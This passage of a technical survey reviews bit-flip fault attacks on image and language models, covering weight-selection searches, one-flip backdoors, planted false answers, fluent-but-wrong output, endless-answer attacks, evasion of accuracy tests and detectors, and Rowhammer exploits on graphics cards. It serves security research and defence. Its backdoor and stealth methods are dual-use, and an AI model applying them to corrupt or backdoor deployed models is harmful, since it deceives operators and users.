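In 2019, Rakin and colleagues needed 13 flips to destroy ResNet-18's accuracy, as described earlier. In a comparison in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, their method needed 17 flips to remove 99.7% of the accuracy of VGG-11, another image network. Their main contribution was the search for which bits to flip. Producing those flips in physical memory is a separate problem.

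The memory needed to compute gradients is a practical obstacle for language models. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that computing them for LLaMA-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, takes about 68 GB, while the weights alone take 16 GB. Several later methods therefore replace the gradient with something that takes less memory.

### Sign flips chosen without data

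The method that requires the least computation needs no examples and never runs the model. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, the attacker flips the signs of the weights with the largest absolute values in the first few layers.

The reasoning starts from the same estimate as before. Training stops when the gradients are close to zero, so the curvature term dominates. Flipping the sign of a weight θ changes it by −2θ, and the loss then rises by roughly

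½ × H × (2θ)² = 2Hθ²

where H is the curvature for that weight. If H is similar across a layer, the largest weights do the most damage. A sign flip on a weight of 0.75 would raise the loss 225 times as much as one on a weight of 0.05.

The damage from flipping a bit depends on the weight's position in the network as well as its size. In ShuffleNetV2, an image network whose largest weights lie in its later layers, flipping the sign of the largest weight in the whole network removed 0.13% of the accuracy. Flipping the sign of the largest weight in the first ten layers removed 93.9%. Early layers of an image network detect simple patterns such as edges, and all later layers depend on them.

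The researchers also limited the attack to one flip per kernel, a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image. Two flips in the same kernel can partly cancel. For example, if two weights contribute +3 and −3 to a sum, flipping both signs leaves the total unchanged.

Ten sign flips chosen in this way removed more than 60% of the accuracy of 43 of 48 ImageNet networks. In many of the networks, even 100,000 random sign flips did not consistently reduce accuracy. This difference helps explain why *Terminal Brain Damage* dismissed sign flips. On its ImageNet networks, that study tested only the highest exponent bit of a random sample of weights, so it could not have found a few critical sign bits among millions.

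A second version of the attack runs the model once, forwards and backwards, on random input, then scores each weight by combining its size with an estimate from the gradient. The table shows how both versions performed on three language models answering 50 mathematics questions. The random flips were all in the first five blocks of layers.

| Model | Accuracy before | Chosen by size alone | Chosen with one run on random input | Random sign flips |
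|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 78% | 0% after 2 flips | 0% after 4 | 70% after 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 0% after 14 | 4% after 4 | 80% after 100 |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94% | 0% after 32 | 0% after 17 | 92% after 100 |

The fall from 39 correct answers out of 50 to none is far too large to be chance, although with so few questions the damaged model's true accuracy could still be up to about 6%. The damaged Qwen3-30B model repeated one sentence over and over instead of attempting the mathematics.

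This result is surprising because the model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks ("experts"). The two flips were in two different experts, so tokens that use other experts might have been unaffected. The researchers suggest that the damage spreads through attention, which lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In one test with an exponent flip, the model used the damaged expert while processing the question but not for the first few tokens of its answer, and the answer was still gibberish from the start.

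Exponent flips did even more damage. A single chosen flip of the highest exponent bit reduced all three models to 0%.

The best layers to attack also varied between models. Limiting the flips to the first five blocks worked best for Qwen3-30B and Nemotron Nano. In Qwen3-4B, however, 30 flips chosen by size in those blocks removed only 2.3% of the accuracy, while 14 chosen from the whole model removed all of it. An attacker who never runs the model can't tell in advance which choice is better.

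### Attacks that don't need the victim's weights

Choosing the largest weights still requires reading them. Almalky and colleagues instead assume that the victim keeps its weights private but uses a known architecture. The attacker does the search on a public model with the same architecture:

1. Feed any public text to the public model and find the layer that most changes the spread (standard deviation) of the activations.
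2. In that layer, score each weight by its size times the size of the activations it multiplies.
3. Flip the top bit of each high-scoring weight in turn, keep the most damaging flip and record its position.
4. Repeat until the public model fails, then flip the same positions in the victim.

They tested this on six language models with 7 to 13 billion weights, in 8-bit and 4-bit formats. They report that the same sequence of positions worked across different tasks and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task).

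The phrase "without knowledge of weights" can apply only to the victim's weights, because the scores depend on the weights of the public model. The scores carry over if the victim is a fine-tuned copy of that model, because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. Two models trained separately from different random starting points can have their largest weights in different places even if they share an architecture, so there is no reason to expect the recorded positions to match. The attack therefore mainly threatens private models built on public ones.

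Abumandour and colleagues avoid this limit by choosing whole blocks of numbers rather than individual bits. Quantized networks keep some numbers, such as biases, in formats with more bits, where a flip can do far more damage. In language models, these include normalization weights, which rescale activations between layers. An attacker can identify these blocks from the model's structure, and any bit in them will work as a target.

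One reason this works is that a bias affects every output of its channel (one of the parallel sets of activations in a layer). In ResNet-18, a typical random flip in the high-precision numbers changed 54% of all activations by more than a tenth and reduced accuracy by 75 percentage points. A typical random flip in the 8-bit weights changed 1% of activations and did not affect accuracy.

Assuming every bit flip lands in the intended block, the attack reduced each of ten models, including four language models, to chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs. For each model, half of the successful runs needed no more than 24 flips.

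In simulated memory where only one bit in 100 million can flip, Abumandour and colleagues' attack reduced the model's accuracy to chance in up to 84% of runs. Three earlier attacks, including progressive bit search, never did, because they rely on flipping particular bits, and few or none of those bits will be in memory cells weak enough to flip. Abumandour and colleagues also ran their attack on a real machine.

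Fine-tuning did not remove the weakness. In another experiment, the victim kept training six image and audio networks for 50 passes through the data, while the attacker flipped up to four bits in each pass. Four of the networks ended at chance accuracy in every run. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 fell from above 94% accuracy to averages of 16.4% and 24.6%.

### Can one bit break a quantized language model?

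In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen and DeepSeek models in GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into one file. Their scanner selected 15 bits in three groups, one for each kind of failure they were meant to cause, and they compared these with 15 random bits. They report that accuracy averaged 5.2% for the most damaging group and 57.3% for the random bits.

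These results need independent confirmation. The paper describes its trials as "500-bit flip units", which is hard to reconcile with a test of single bits. It also reports zero accuracy for flips in the file's header, but a damaged header may stop the file from loading, in which case the result would not be evidence about the model's weights.

Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) make a more careful comparison in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*. They note that an earlier attack, SBFA, looks for the single most damaging bit; Almalky and colleagues list it among the attacks that need the victim's weights, gradients and data. Finding one such bit doesn't show how rare such bits are, so Wang and colleagues chose 64 bits with each of five other methods. They flipped each bit separately and restored the model after each flip. They did all of this in software,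 with the attacked weights in INT8.

The table shows how many of the 64 flips removed at least 10% of a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. AttentionBreaker, an earlier attack, uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies sets of candidate weights and selects among them.

| Method of choosing bits | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weights, model never run | 0 | 0 | 1 |
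| Largest weights, one run on random input | 12 | 0 | 13 |
| Method of Almalky and colleagues | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| AttentionBreaker | 64 | 0 | 63 |
| Progressive bit search | 4 | 5 | 45 |

Flipping one bit is enough to corrupt some quantized language models. No method for finding such bits was best on all three models. AttentionBreaker succeeded with almost every bit it chose in Llama and Mistral but with none in Gemma, where only progressive bit search found any that worked. These methods were mostly designed to choose sets of bits, so a set may be harmful even if few of its bits are harmful alone.

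Choosing the largest weights worked badly here, perhaps partly because of the number format. In a floating-point format, a sign flip changes a weight by twice its own size, so larger weights change more. In INT8, flipping the top bit of any weight in a block changes that weight by the same amount, 128 steps (a stored 127, for example, becomes −1), so choosing the largest weights doesn't produce larger changes.

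A bit flip can also damage a model with little loss of accuracy. Of the flips that progressive bit search chose in Llama-2-7B, 18 made the model give the same answer, nearly always "A", to more than half of the questions. At least 14 of those 18 removed less than a tenth of its accuracy.

### From one model to others built on it

Developers often build a new model from an existing one, and dangerous bits can carry over. *Terminal Brain Damage* tested this with public image networks, keeping the first ten layers fixed and retraining the rest to recognise traffic signs or flowers. All the vulnerable weights found in the fixed layers were also vulnerable in the new networks, as were more than half of those in the retrained layers. An attacker could therefore search a public network for vulnerable weights and use the results against a private network built from it.

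Wang and colleagues tested whether the same is true of vision-language models, which developers usually build by connecting an image encoder to an existing language model. They took the bits they had chosen in the three language models and, without a new search, flipped the same positions in nine vision-language models built from those models. The additional training had changed the text weights and their scale factors, so flipping the same position could change a weight by a different amount.

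Most of the damaging bits found in the base models still worked in the models built on them. Of the 64 bits that AttentionBreaker chose in Mistral-7B, 62 or 63 removed at least half of the accuracy in each vision-language model built on it. All 64 that it chose in Llama-2-7B did the same in all three models built on that model. In the Gemma-based models, 5 or 6 of the bits from progressive bit search had that effect, but none of the bits from the other methods did.

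Only one of the 64 AttentionBreaker bits removed half of the accuracy of Llama-2-7B itself. The difference from the vision-language models comes at least partly from the tests, so it doesn't necessarily mean that those models were more fragile. The language model answered multiple-choice questions with four options and got 47.1% of them right before the attack. Random guessing would still get about 25% right, a loss of only 47% of the original accuracy. The vision-language models had to write their answers, so a broken model could score close to zero. By a separate measure of how well the language model predicts text, 61 of the 64 flips did severe damage.

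### Does redundancy protect large models?

How well a large network tolerates a few wrong numbers depends on the number format and on whether somebody chose them. Engineers can often remove many of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy, and random errors in the rest tend to do little harm. Many researchers concluded that large networks have enough redundancy to absorb a few errors.

It is doubtful that 32-bit networks can tolerate even random bit flips. About 42% of the weights tested in VGG16 had a dangerous top exponent bit. Because that is one of the 32 bits in each weight, *Terminal Brain Damage* estimates that a random flip in the network's weights has at least a 1.3% chance of doing serious damage. At that rate, 100 random flips would have a 73% chance of including at least one dangerous bit. In the 8-bit ResNet-18 tested by Rakin and colleagues, 100 random flips made almost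 no difference.

Unquantized language models may be at similar risk. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight reduced Qwen3-30B's score from 78% to 6%. In a 16-bit format, each weight has one such bit, so if this result were typical, about one in 16 random flips would ruin the model, but one example can't establish that.

Quantized language models withstand random flips much better, though not perfectly. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026), which mainly proposes a defence, reports 500 random trials in software on OPT-125M, a small language model with INT8 weights. Each bit had a 3 × 10⁻⁴ probability of flipping. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text, and a perplexity of 100 is equivalent to guessing among 100 equally likely tokens. It rose above 100 in 26 trials (5.2%) and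 reached 6,442 in the worst one. In most of the other trials, it stayed close to normal.

That error rate is high enough that each trial flipped roughly 200,000 of the about 680 million bits in those weights. Liu and Chen repeatedly subdivided the flipped bits from representative failed trials and found single bits that could cause the collapse on their own. If every failure had such a cause, and each critical bit were enough by itself, a failure rate of 5.2% would imply about 180 critical bits in the whole model. A random flip would then have roughly a one in four million chance of hitting a critical bit, while an attacker who knew where those bits were would need only one flip.

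The critical bits that Liu and Chen traced all belonged to weights that multiply the same activation. Its size reached about 6, while neighbouring activations were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2. When a weight changes, the error in the layer's output is the change times the activation:

error in output = activation × change in weight

The top-bit flip in the earlier example changes a weight by 1.28, which makes the output wrong by about 0.26 if the activation is 0.2, but by about 7.7 if the activation is 6. Almalky and colleagues use unusually large activations to find vulnerable weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that differences in these activations may partly explain why Gemma was harder to damage, but they have not tested this.

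Making a model larger does not reliably make it harder to damage. *Terminal Brain Damage* compared two versions of a digit-recognition network, one with about four times as many weights. Half of the weights in each were vulnerable, so the larger network had about four times as many vulnerable weights. The sign-flip researchers compared small and large models in five families of image networks and found no clear relationship between size and vulnerability. Yan and colleagues report that smaller language models are easier to damage, but they also describe the correlation between size and robustness as negative, which would mean that larger models are easier to damage.

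The sign-flip experiments tested three language models. When the attacker chose which weights to flip by magnitude alone, the largest model, with 30 billion weights, failed after the fewest flips. Redundancy did not protect it, but the three models also differ in design, so this doesn't show that larger models are weaker.

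## What can altered weights make a model do besides fail?

If a model answers every question with gibberish, its operator will soon reload it from a clean file, so an attacker who wants a lasting effect needs the model to still seem to work.

*One bit Flip is All You Need* (2023) lists three goals for bit-flip attacks: reducing accuracy to chance, planting a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present), and changing the answers to particular ordinary inputs. Later work on language models added two more goals, making the model produce fluent but wrong text and making it give answers that do not end.

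### How the objective changes

Progressive bit search and similar methods look for flips that raise the loss on everything. A stealthy attacker wants to raise it on some inputs and hold it steady on the rest. The aim is roughly

maximise over sets of flips: (rise in loss on the chosen inputs) − λ × (rise in loss on all other inputs)

with a limit on the number of flips. To get one specific wrong answer, the attacker replaces the first term with the fall in the loss for that answer.

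The number λ sets how much the attacker cares about stealth. Suppose one flip raises the loss by 5 on the chosen inputs and by 3 on the others, while a second flip raises them by 2 and 0.1. With λ = 1, the flips score 2 and 1.9, so the first is slightly better. With λ = 2, they score −1 and 1.8, so the attacker picks the second.

Nobody can measure the loss on all other inputs, so attackers measure it on a small sample. Their search doesn't account for damage outside that sample, and researchers will also miss that damage if their tests are narrow.

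### A hidden trigger from a single flip

In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in image networks by flipping one bit. Their attack, ONEFLIP, assumes a white-box attacker who can run a program on the same machine as the model and has a small set of ordinary images (1,024 in the experiments). The attacker must also be able to give the model images that contain the trigger, but doesn't need access to its training.

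The final layer of an image network computes a score for each label. Suppose one activation is 0.1 for an ordinary image, and its weight for the attacker's chosen label is 0.75. It adds 0.075 to that label's score. Flipping the lowest exponent bit turns 0.75 into 1.5, so the activation now adds 0.15, which will rarely change the answer. But if a trigger raises the activation to 10, the activation adds 15. It also adds to the other labels' scores, but through smaller weights, so a label with a weight of 0.2 gains only 2.

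The attack has four steps:

1. List the positive final-layer weights that a single exponent flip would raise above 1. In FP32, their exponent field has a 0 in the top position and exactly one other 0. Flipping that other 0 always gives a value from 1 to just under 2. For example, 0.1 becomes 1.6.
2. Try each flip on a copy of the model, and discard any that lowers accuracy on the sample images by more than 0.1%.
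3. For each remaining weight, use gradients to design a pattern that makes its activation as large as possible when blended into an image, while altering the image as little as possible.
4. Keep the combinations of weight and trigger that work on every sample image, and flip one of those bits in the victim's memory.

Earlier attacks often fixed the trigger first and then searched for bits to match it, which took many more flips. ONEFLIP chooses the bit first because a single flip leaves few options. Most weights lie between −1 and 1. Flipping any bit below the top exponent bit keeps their magnitude below 2, while flipping the top one usually makes them so large that the model stops working normally. The trigger therefore has to produce a large activation.

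| Images | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Triggered images given the chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | VGG-16 | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B-16 | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% |

On ImageNet, the loss is one or two images in 50,000. The trigger and the flip each have little effect alone. On CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the images belong to the chosen class anyway, the network gave the chosen label to 14.3% of images with only the trigger and 10.2% with only the flip.

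An attacker who can alter images could also use adversarial examples without changing the weights. Li and colleagues tested a single perturbation designed to make the model assign the chosen label to any image, and it succeeded on 29% to 56% of images, depending on the dataset. After the flip, by contrast, one fixed trigger works on nearly every image.

The evidence that ONEFLIP preserves accuracy is strong, but the evidence that it evades backdoor detectors is weaker. Li and colleagues call the attack practically immune to these detectors because operators usually run them before deployment, and the flip comes afterwards. However, they report no test of a detector on a flipped model. They also suggest borrowing less visible triggers from other attacks to get past input filters. But ONEFLIP's trigger has to raise one particular activation, and in their own tests less visible triggers raised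 it less.

When Li and colleagues retrained the models for up to five more passes through the training data, the attack's average success rate fell to about 13% on CIFAR-10 and to between 1% and 5% on the other datasets. The best combination of weight and trigger still worked on at least 98.9% of images in every case, but an attacker who can't see the retrained weights would have to find it by trial and error. Li and colleagues consider the practical risk low because the attacker needs both the model's weights and access to the machine it runs on.

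Li, Luo and Zeng, three members of the team, extended the idea to quantized networks in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025). They report an average success rate of 98.9% and no average loss of accuracy.

### A chosen false answer

A backdoor works only when someone supplies the trigger, whereas in TFL, the attack by Guo and colleagues described earlier, an ordinary user gets the false answer by asking the chosen question.

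The attacker's loss counts only the tokens of the false answer, such as "John Adams" for the first president of the United States. In each round, the search shortlists 100 bit flips by their estimated effect, much as progressive bit search does, and tries them one at a time. It scores each flip by how much it lowers the attacker's loss, minus a penalty for worse performance on unrelated material, usually a multiple-choice test called MMLU. It then keeps the flip with the highest score and starts the next round.

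In the main experiments, all the flips were in the last layer, which computes a score for every possible next token. Each weight there affects the score of only one token, so up to 14 flips directly change the scores of at most 14 tokens. The attack produced both of its false answers in all three language models, in INT8 and in BF16.

Guo and colleagues say the models otherwise perform well, but their main results omit the unmodified models' scores. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for the same three models before any attack. The table compares the two sets of INT8 results on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

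| Model | TFL flips | TriviaQA, unmodified | TriviaQA, after TFL | GSM8K, unmodified | GSM8K, after TFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 74.8% | 36% | 65.7% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 70.9% | 48% | 76.0% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7 | 74.7% | 52% | 83.2% | 65% |

These figures suggest a loss of 23 to 39 percentage points on factual questions. The comparison is rough because the two teams evidently ran the tests differently. Guo and colleagues switched off the DeepSeek model's reasoning, and their mathematics score for Qwen3-8B after the attack was higher than Xu and colleagues' score before it.

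The TFL experiments provide further evidence of this. Qwen3-8B scored 62% on TriviaQA after three flips that targeted only a question about the highest mountain, but 49% after a single flip that targeted only the question about the president. Unless the mountain flips improved the model, the president flip lowered its score by at least 13 points. The false answer to the president question was William Henry Harrison, so one possible reason is that a flip that favours "William" may also favour it in other questions about people. That would fit with Qwen's mathematics score, which held up, but the experiments don't test this explanation.

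The attacker's choice of falsehood is also limited. One flip made Qwen3-8B name Harrison, whose first name was already among the 20 highest-scoring tokens at that point in the answer, but it took eight to make the model say "Sakiko", a name unrelated to the question. Making it give two such unrelated answers took 32 flips and reduced its reading comprehension score to 52%, compared with 76% after the four flips for the two plausible answers.

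Restricting the search to the last layer also limited the damage. When the search covered all of Llama-3.1-8B, four flips were enough to produce the false answers, but the model then scored 0% in mathematics and 6% on TriviaQA, even with the penalty for damage.

There is limited evidence that TFL doesn't change unrelated answers. The tests used only two target questions, and broad benchmarks don't show whether a model still answers other questions about presidents or mountains correctly.

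### Fluent text that is wrong

Xu and colleagues tried to make a model get most things wrong but still write readable sentences. They assume a white-box attacker and a model running on a small device, such as a phone. Such devices usually lack error-correcting memory.

Perplexity is the exponential of the usual loss for language models, so raising the loss makes the text less natural as well as less accurate. An unmodified INT8 Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 19.5 on Wikipedia text, a loss of 3.0. An earlier attack that aimed only at damage raised the perplexity to about 550,000, a loss of 13.2, and the model wrote gibberish.

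SilentStriker replaces the usual loss with two terms:

attack loss = (total probability of key words)² + perplexity

To find the key words, the attacker has the model answer two simple questions and removes words such as pronouns and prepositions from the answers. For a question about the tallest mountain, the remaining words include "Everest" and "Himalayas". The first term of the attack loss falls as these words become less likely, and the second keeps the sentences fluent. The search is a form of progressive bit search that flips ten bits at a time, all in one block of weights, and keeps the set that gives the lowest loss.

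The experiments covered five models with 3 to 32 billion weights, using 50 flips in INT8 and 100 in a 4-bit floating-point format. Accuracy on three tests fell to between 0% and 12.6%. In the INT8 version of Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics accuracy fell from 65.7% to 7.6% and perplexity rose to 60.4. Both terms of the loss were necessary. Without the perplexity term, accuracy fell to zero but perplexity reached 22,000. Accuracy stayed at 63.1% without the key words.

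The evidence that the output still seems natural comes mainly from GPT-4o's ratings of the text on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama's average rating on the mathematics test fell only from 66 to 63. But GPT-4o was instructed to be very lenient and to ignore whether the text was correct, logical or coherent. Even meaningless text could get 60 to 80 if some words or phrases were recognisable. Even with these lenient rules, ratings for the DeepSeek model's answers to factual questions fell from 90 to 52.

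The examples are also mixed. When asked for the tallest mountain, the attacked Llama named Mauna Kea in a normal sentence, which a user could take for an ordinary mistake. But it answered a question about the boiling point of water by writing that it was hoping for "something like 0.7C or 1.2C", which most people would find odd.

Xu and colleagues also describe earlier work in which a few flips weakened a language model's training to refuse harmful requests, with little effect on its ordinary performance.

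### Answers that do not end

A language model stops writing when it picks a special end token. If altered weights make that token very unlikely, the model continues every user's answer until it reaches a length limit, and somebody pays for the extra computation. Attackers can also cause long answers with specially written prompts, but they pay for those answers themselves.

*BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) flips bits to lengthen a model's answers. It assumes a white-box attacker who rents space on the server that runs the model, and it changes only the row of last-layer weights that computes the end token's score. The search first treats each bit as a number that can vary between 0 and 1, so that it can use gradients. It then tests the most promising real flips, keeps the one that produces the longest answers, and repeats.

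Changing this row leaves the scores of all other tokens unchanged. Suppose the end token has a probability of 0.6, "and" has 0.3 and "but" has 0.1. If the flips reduce the end token's probability to almost zero, the other two rise to about 0.75 and 0.25, so "and" is still three times as likely as "but". A model that always picks the top-scoring token would write the same text as before up to the point where it should have stopped.

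In tests on ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion weights, flipping one to four bits in the weights made responses to at least 90 of 100 prompts run to the limit of 2,048 tokens. In Llama-3-8B, a single flip raised the average response length from 260 tokens to 2,048.

Yan, Li and colleagues argue that the unchanged ratios guarantee that the text suffers little. The calculation holds for any one token, but it can't show that the text stays sensible after the answer is complete. They report that in several cases the extra text included what appeared to be hidden system prompts.

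The Groundhog attack of Lin and colleagues targets the router in mixture-of-experts models, a small component whose scores determine which experts process each token. The researchers measured how much more often each expert was active when the model produced the end token than at other times. They then searched for bit flips in the router's weights or biases that lowered the scores of the experts most strongly associated with the end token, usually three flips per expert.

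The table shows the version of the attack that selects experts from the whole model, tested on sorting news articles by topic.

| Model | Experts targeted | Increase in answer length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 16 | 131% | 85.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25 | 556% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37 | 2,510% | 83.8% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 40 | 46,400% | 81.0% | 16.0% |

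The percentages are so large partly because the normal answers are very short. With the 1,024-token limit used here, a one-token answer can grow by more than 100,000%. Also, the largest increase came from DeepSeek, which had broken down, with a perplexity above 5 million on two of the other tasks.

How noticeable the attack is depends on the task as well as the model. GPT-OSS lost only one point of accuracy on news articles, but its score for summarising conversations fell from 0.199 to 0.065. That score measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so the extra length may explain some of the fall.

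Lin and colleagues also cite low perplexity as a sign that most of the attacked models still wrote meaningful text. But low perplexity shows only that text is predictable, and text that repeats one sentence over and over is extremely predictable. They report such repetitive loops when they switched the stopping experts off directly.

Some of their most striking results come from switching experts off in this way, without flipping bits. These include the average increase of 5,912% in the paper's abstract and a test in which a coding agent used its maximum number of steps on all ten tasks. They did not flip any bits in physical memory.

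### What an accuracy test would reveal

| Attack | Flips | Reported success | Likely result of an ordinary accuracy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger (Li and colleagues) | 1 | More than 99% of triggered images | No visible change |
| Chosen false answer (Guo and colleagues) | 3 to 14 | Both target questions, in all three models | Probably a clear fall on factual questions |
| Fluent wrong text (Xu and colleagues) | 50 or 100 | Accuracy of 12.6% or less | A very large fall on any subject tested |
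| Endless answers, last layer (Yan, Li and colleagues) | 1 to 4 | At least 90% of prompts reach the limit | Perhaps no change, but far longer answers |
| Endless answers, router (Lin and colleagues) | About 3 per expert | Answers 131% to 46,400% longer on news articles | From a small fall to near collapse, depending on the model |

ONEFLIP is the hardest to find this way, because a test set without the trigger never produces the large activation that the attack depends on. SilentStriker is the easiest, because a short mathematics quiz would expose it. It escapes notice only when people judge a model by how its answers read. Attacks that waste computation are easy to find by recording the length of answers, even if the answers are right.

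Measuring accuracy also misses any change that leaves the final answer the same. In the ONEFLIP example, the flip raises the chosen label's score by 0.075 on an ordinary image, far more than rounding usually changes it. An operator who had saved the exact scores for a few test images could detect the change by recomputing them, provided that at least one of those images activates the altered weight.

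## Can the errors be produced in real hardware?

Many of the experiments so far changed a model's stored bits in software. An outside attacker can't edit those bits directly and has to make the hardware store or compute a wrong value, which engineers call fault injection. Researchers have done this with Rowhammer on processor memory and graphics cards. On small devices, they have also used lasers, electromagnetic pulses and disturbances to the clock or power supply.

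### Why memory cells flip

Computer memory (DRAM) stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to restore every row of cells many times a second. Chen, Liu and colleagues explain in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* how the Rowhammer attack exploits this leakage. Each access to a row switches the voltage on the wire that controls it, which makes cells in nearby rows leak faster. If a program accesses one row often enough before the memory restores the neighbouring rows, a cell in those rows can lose so much charge that it reads as the opposite value.

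The usual access controls check which memory a program reads and writes. They don't stop this program because it never accesses the row that changes, and all of its reads are permitted.

The problem has grown as memory makers have fitted more cells into each chip. Figures collected in *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) show that the number of accesses needed to flip a bit fell by more than 90% between DDR3 and DDR4, two generations of processor memory. Manufacturers responded with a built-in defence that gives extra refreshes to the rows next to heavily used ones, but attackers have since bypassed it in several types of memory.

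To corrupt a model this way, an attacker first needs to run code on the machine that holds it. The memory must also contain a cell weak enough to flip, and the bit the attacker wants to change must be stored in that cell. The cell has to flip in the right direction, and a weak cell usually flips in only one, because leakage can only drain its charge. A full charge stands for 1 in some cells and 0 in others. A cell that flips from 0 to 1 is useless if the target bit is already 1.

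### Attacks on processor memory

DeepHammer (2020), an early demonstration on physical memory, flipped bits in neural network weights stored in DDR3. Chen and colleagues note that the attacker needed to know the victim's weights and have permission to read the model file.

Chen and colleagues removed both requirements by attacking a model's code. Developers sometimes compile a model into a stand-alone program so that it runs faster on processors and small devices. The weights are still data in that program, but the structure of the network becomes machine instructions, and a flipped bit can turn one instruction into another. In the two-weight network described at the start, a loop that stopped one step early would return 1.5 instead of 1, even though both weights were intact.

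The attacker only needs to know the victim model's structure, which is often public. They train or build several models with that structure but different weights, compile them all, and look for bits that break every model when flipped. Flipping those bits is likely to break the victim too, since its instructions are the same. About 70% of the bits chosen this way worked, compared with 2% for a baseline search.

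The team studied 16 compiled image and generative models and found an average of 16,599 vulnerable bits in each. In tests on real DDR4 memory, reducing a model to random guessing took 1.4 bit flips on average, and 71.1% of the successful attacks needed only one. Quantized models were no safer, because rounding the weights doesn't protect the instructions. A defence that checks only the weights would also miss these attacks.

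All of this concerned models running on ordinary processors. When Chen and colleagues presented the work at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, they wrote that it was unclear whether graphics cards were vulnerable.

### GPUHammer

The GPUHammer team, at the University of Toronto, answered that question later the same year. They tested an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. In four of the card's few hundred memory banks (blocks of rows), they found eight cells that flipped, six from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0.

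They used four of these cells to attack five image networks with FP16 weights. One flip reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.02%. The accuracy of the other four networks fell from between 57% and 77% to 0.12% or less.

Those results depend on several conditions:

- The card's error-correcting code, or ECC (extra stored bits that let memory repair some flips), was switched off.
- The attacker and the victim took turns on the same card, and the victim's software allocated memory in a way the attacker could predict.
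- The figures are the worst damage in 50 attempts per model. Each attempt moved the model by a random distance, so that a different weight lay over the weak cell. Fifty attempts took about half an hour.
- The weak cell had to lie under the top exponent bit of a weight. Two of the four cells did. The other two lay under mantissa bits, and no network lost even 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

The number format matters for the same reason. None of the eight cells held the top exponent bit of an FP32 weight, so the team could do little damage to FP32 models with them.

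Lin and colleagues could use trial and error instead of working out which weights were vulnerable. *Terminal Brain Damage*, which they describe as a simulation, had found that flipping the top exponent bit does serious harm in nearly half of all weights, so a few attempts were likely to be enough. On average, models lost 20% of their accuracy after two attempts and more than 99% after eight.

Attacks that need particular bits are much harder with so few weak cells. Eight flips in four banks is about 16 per gigabyte, or one bit in 540 million. A language model with 8 billion FP16 weights takes up about 16 GB, so at that rate it would occupy roughly 240 weak cells. If those cells were spread evenly over the 16 bit positions, about 15 would hold a top exponent bit, which is plenty for an attacker who only wants to break the model. But an attacker who needs 3 to 14 specific bits, as in the attacks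 that plant a false answer, would have to match each one to a suitable cell.

### From bit flips to control of the machine

In 2026, three teams presented attacks on graphics cards with a different target, the page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. Graphics cards keep these tables in their own memory, where Rowhammer can flip their bits. If a flip changes an entry in the attacker's own table, the attacker's program may be able to read and write memory that belongs to someone else. If the changed entry points to another page table, the attacker can rewrite that table and gain access to everything on the card.

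One useful bit flip in a page table gives the attacker access to all the weights. The attacker can then overwrite as many as they like and no longer needs a weak memory cell at each one.

How far an attacker can get beyond the card depends largely on the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can access. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), the default BIOS settings leave it off.

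In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues note that the GPUHammer team tested a single card and saw only eight flips. Their attack produced about 95 flips per bank on the A6000, compared with two for GPUHammer. With the IOMMU off, the attack gave them control of the host computer's memory. According to heise online's *GPUBreach*, the attack did not open a root shell (a command line with unlimited rights).

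GeForge did open one, also with the IOMMU off. The *GeForge slides* report that the attack works on the GeForce RTX 3060, a widely used desktop card. Tom's Hardware reports 1,171 bit flips on that card and 202 on an A6000.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) works even with the IOMMU on. The attackers used an A6000 with ECC off. NVIDIA's driver, which runs on the host with high privileges, trusts certain data that the card is allowed to write. The attackers corrupted that data to make the driver write to the wrong places in the operating system's memory, which led to a root shell. The IOMMU didn't prevent this because the card accessed only memory it was allowed to access.

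The GPUBreach team also used its access to copy a language model's weights from the card's memory. In another test, the team changed one branch, a point where a program chooses what to do next, in a copy of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for multiplying matrices. Image models that had scored up to 80% then scored 0%. This is the graphics-card counterpart of the attack on compiled models, and checking the weights would not detect it. The team also cites earlier work that used Rowhammer on a graphics card to make language models answer requests they had been trained to refuse.

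### What error-correcting code can repair

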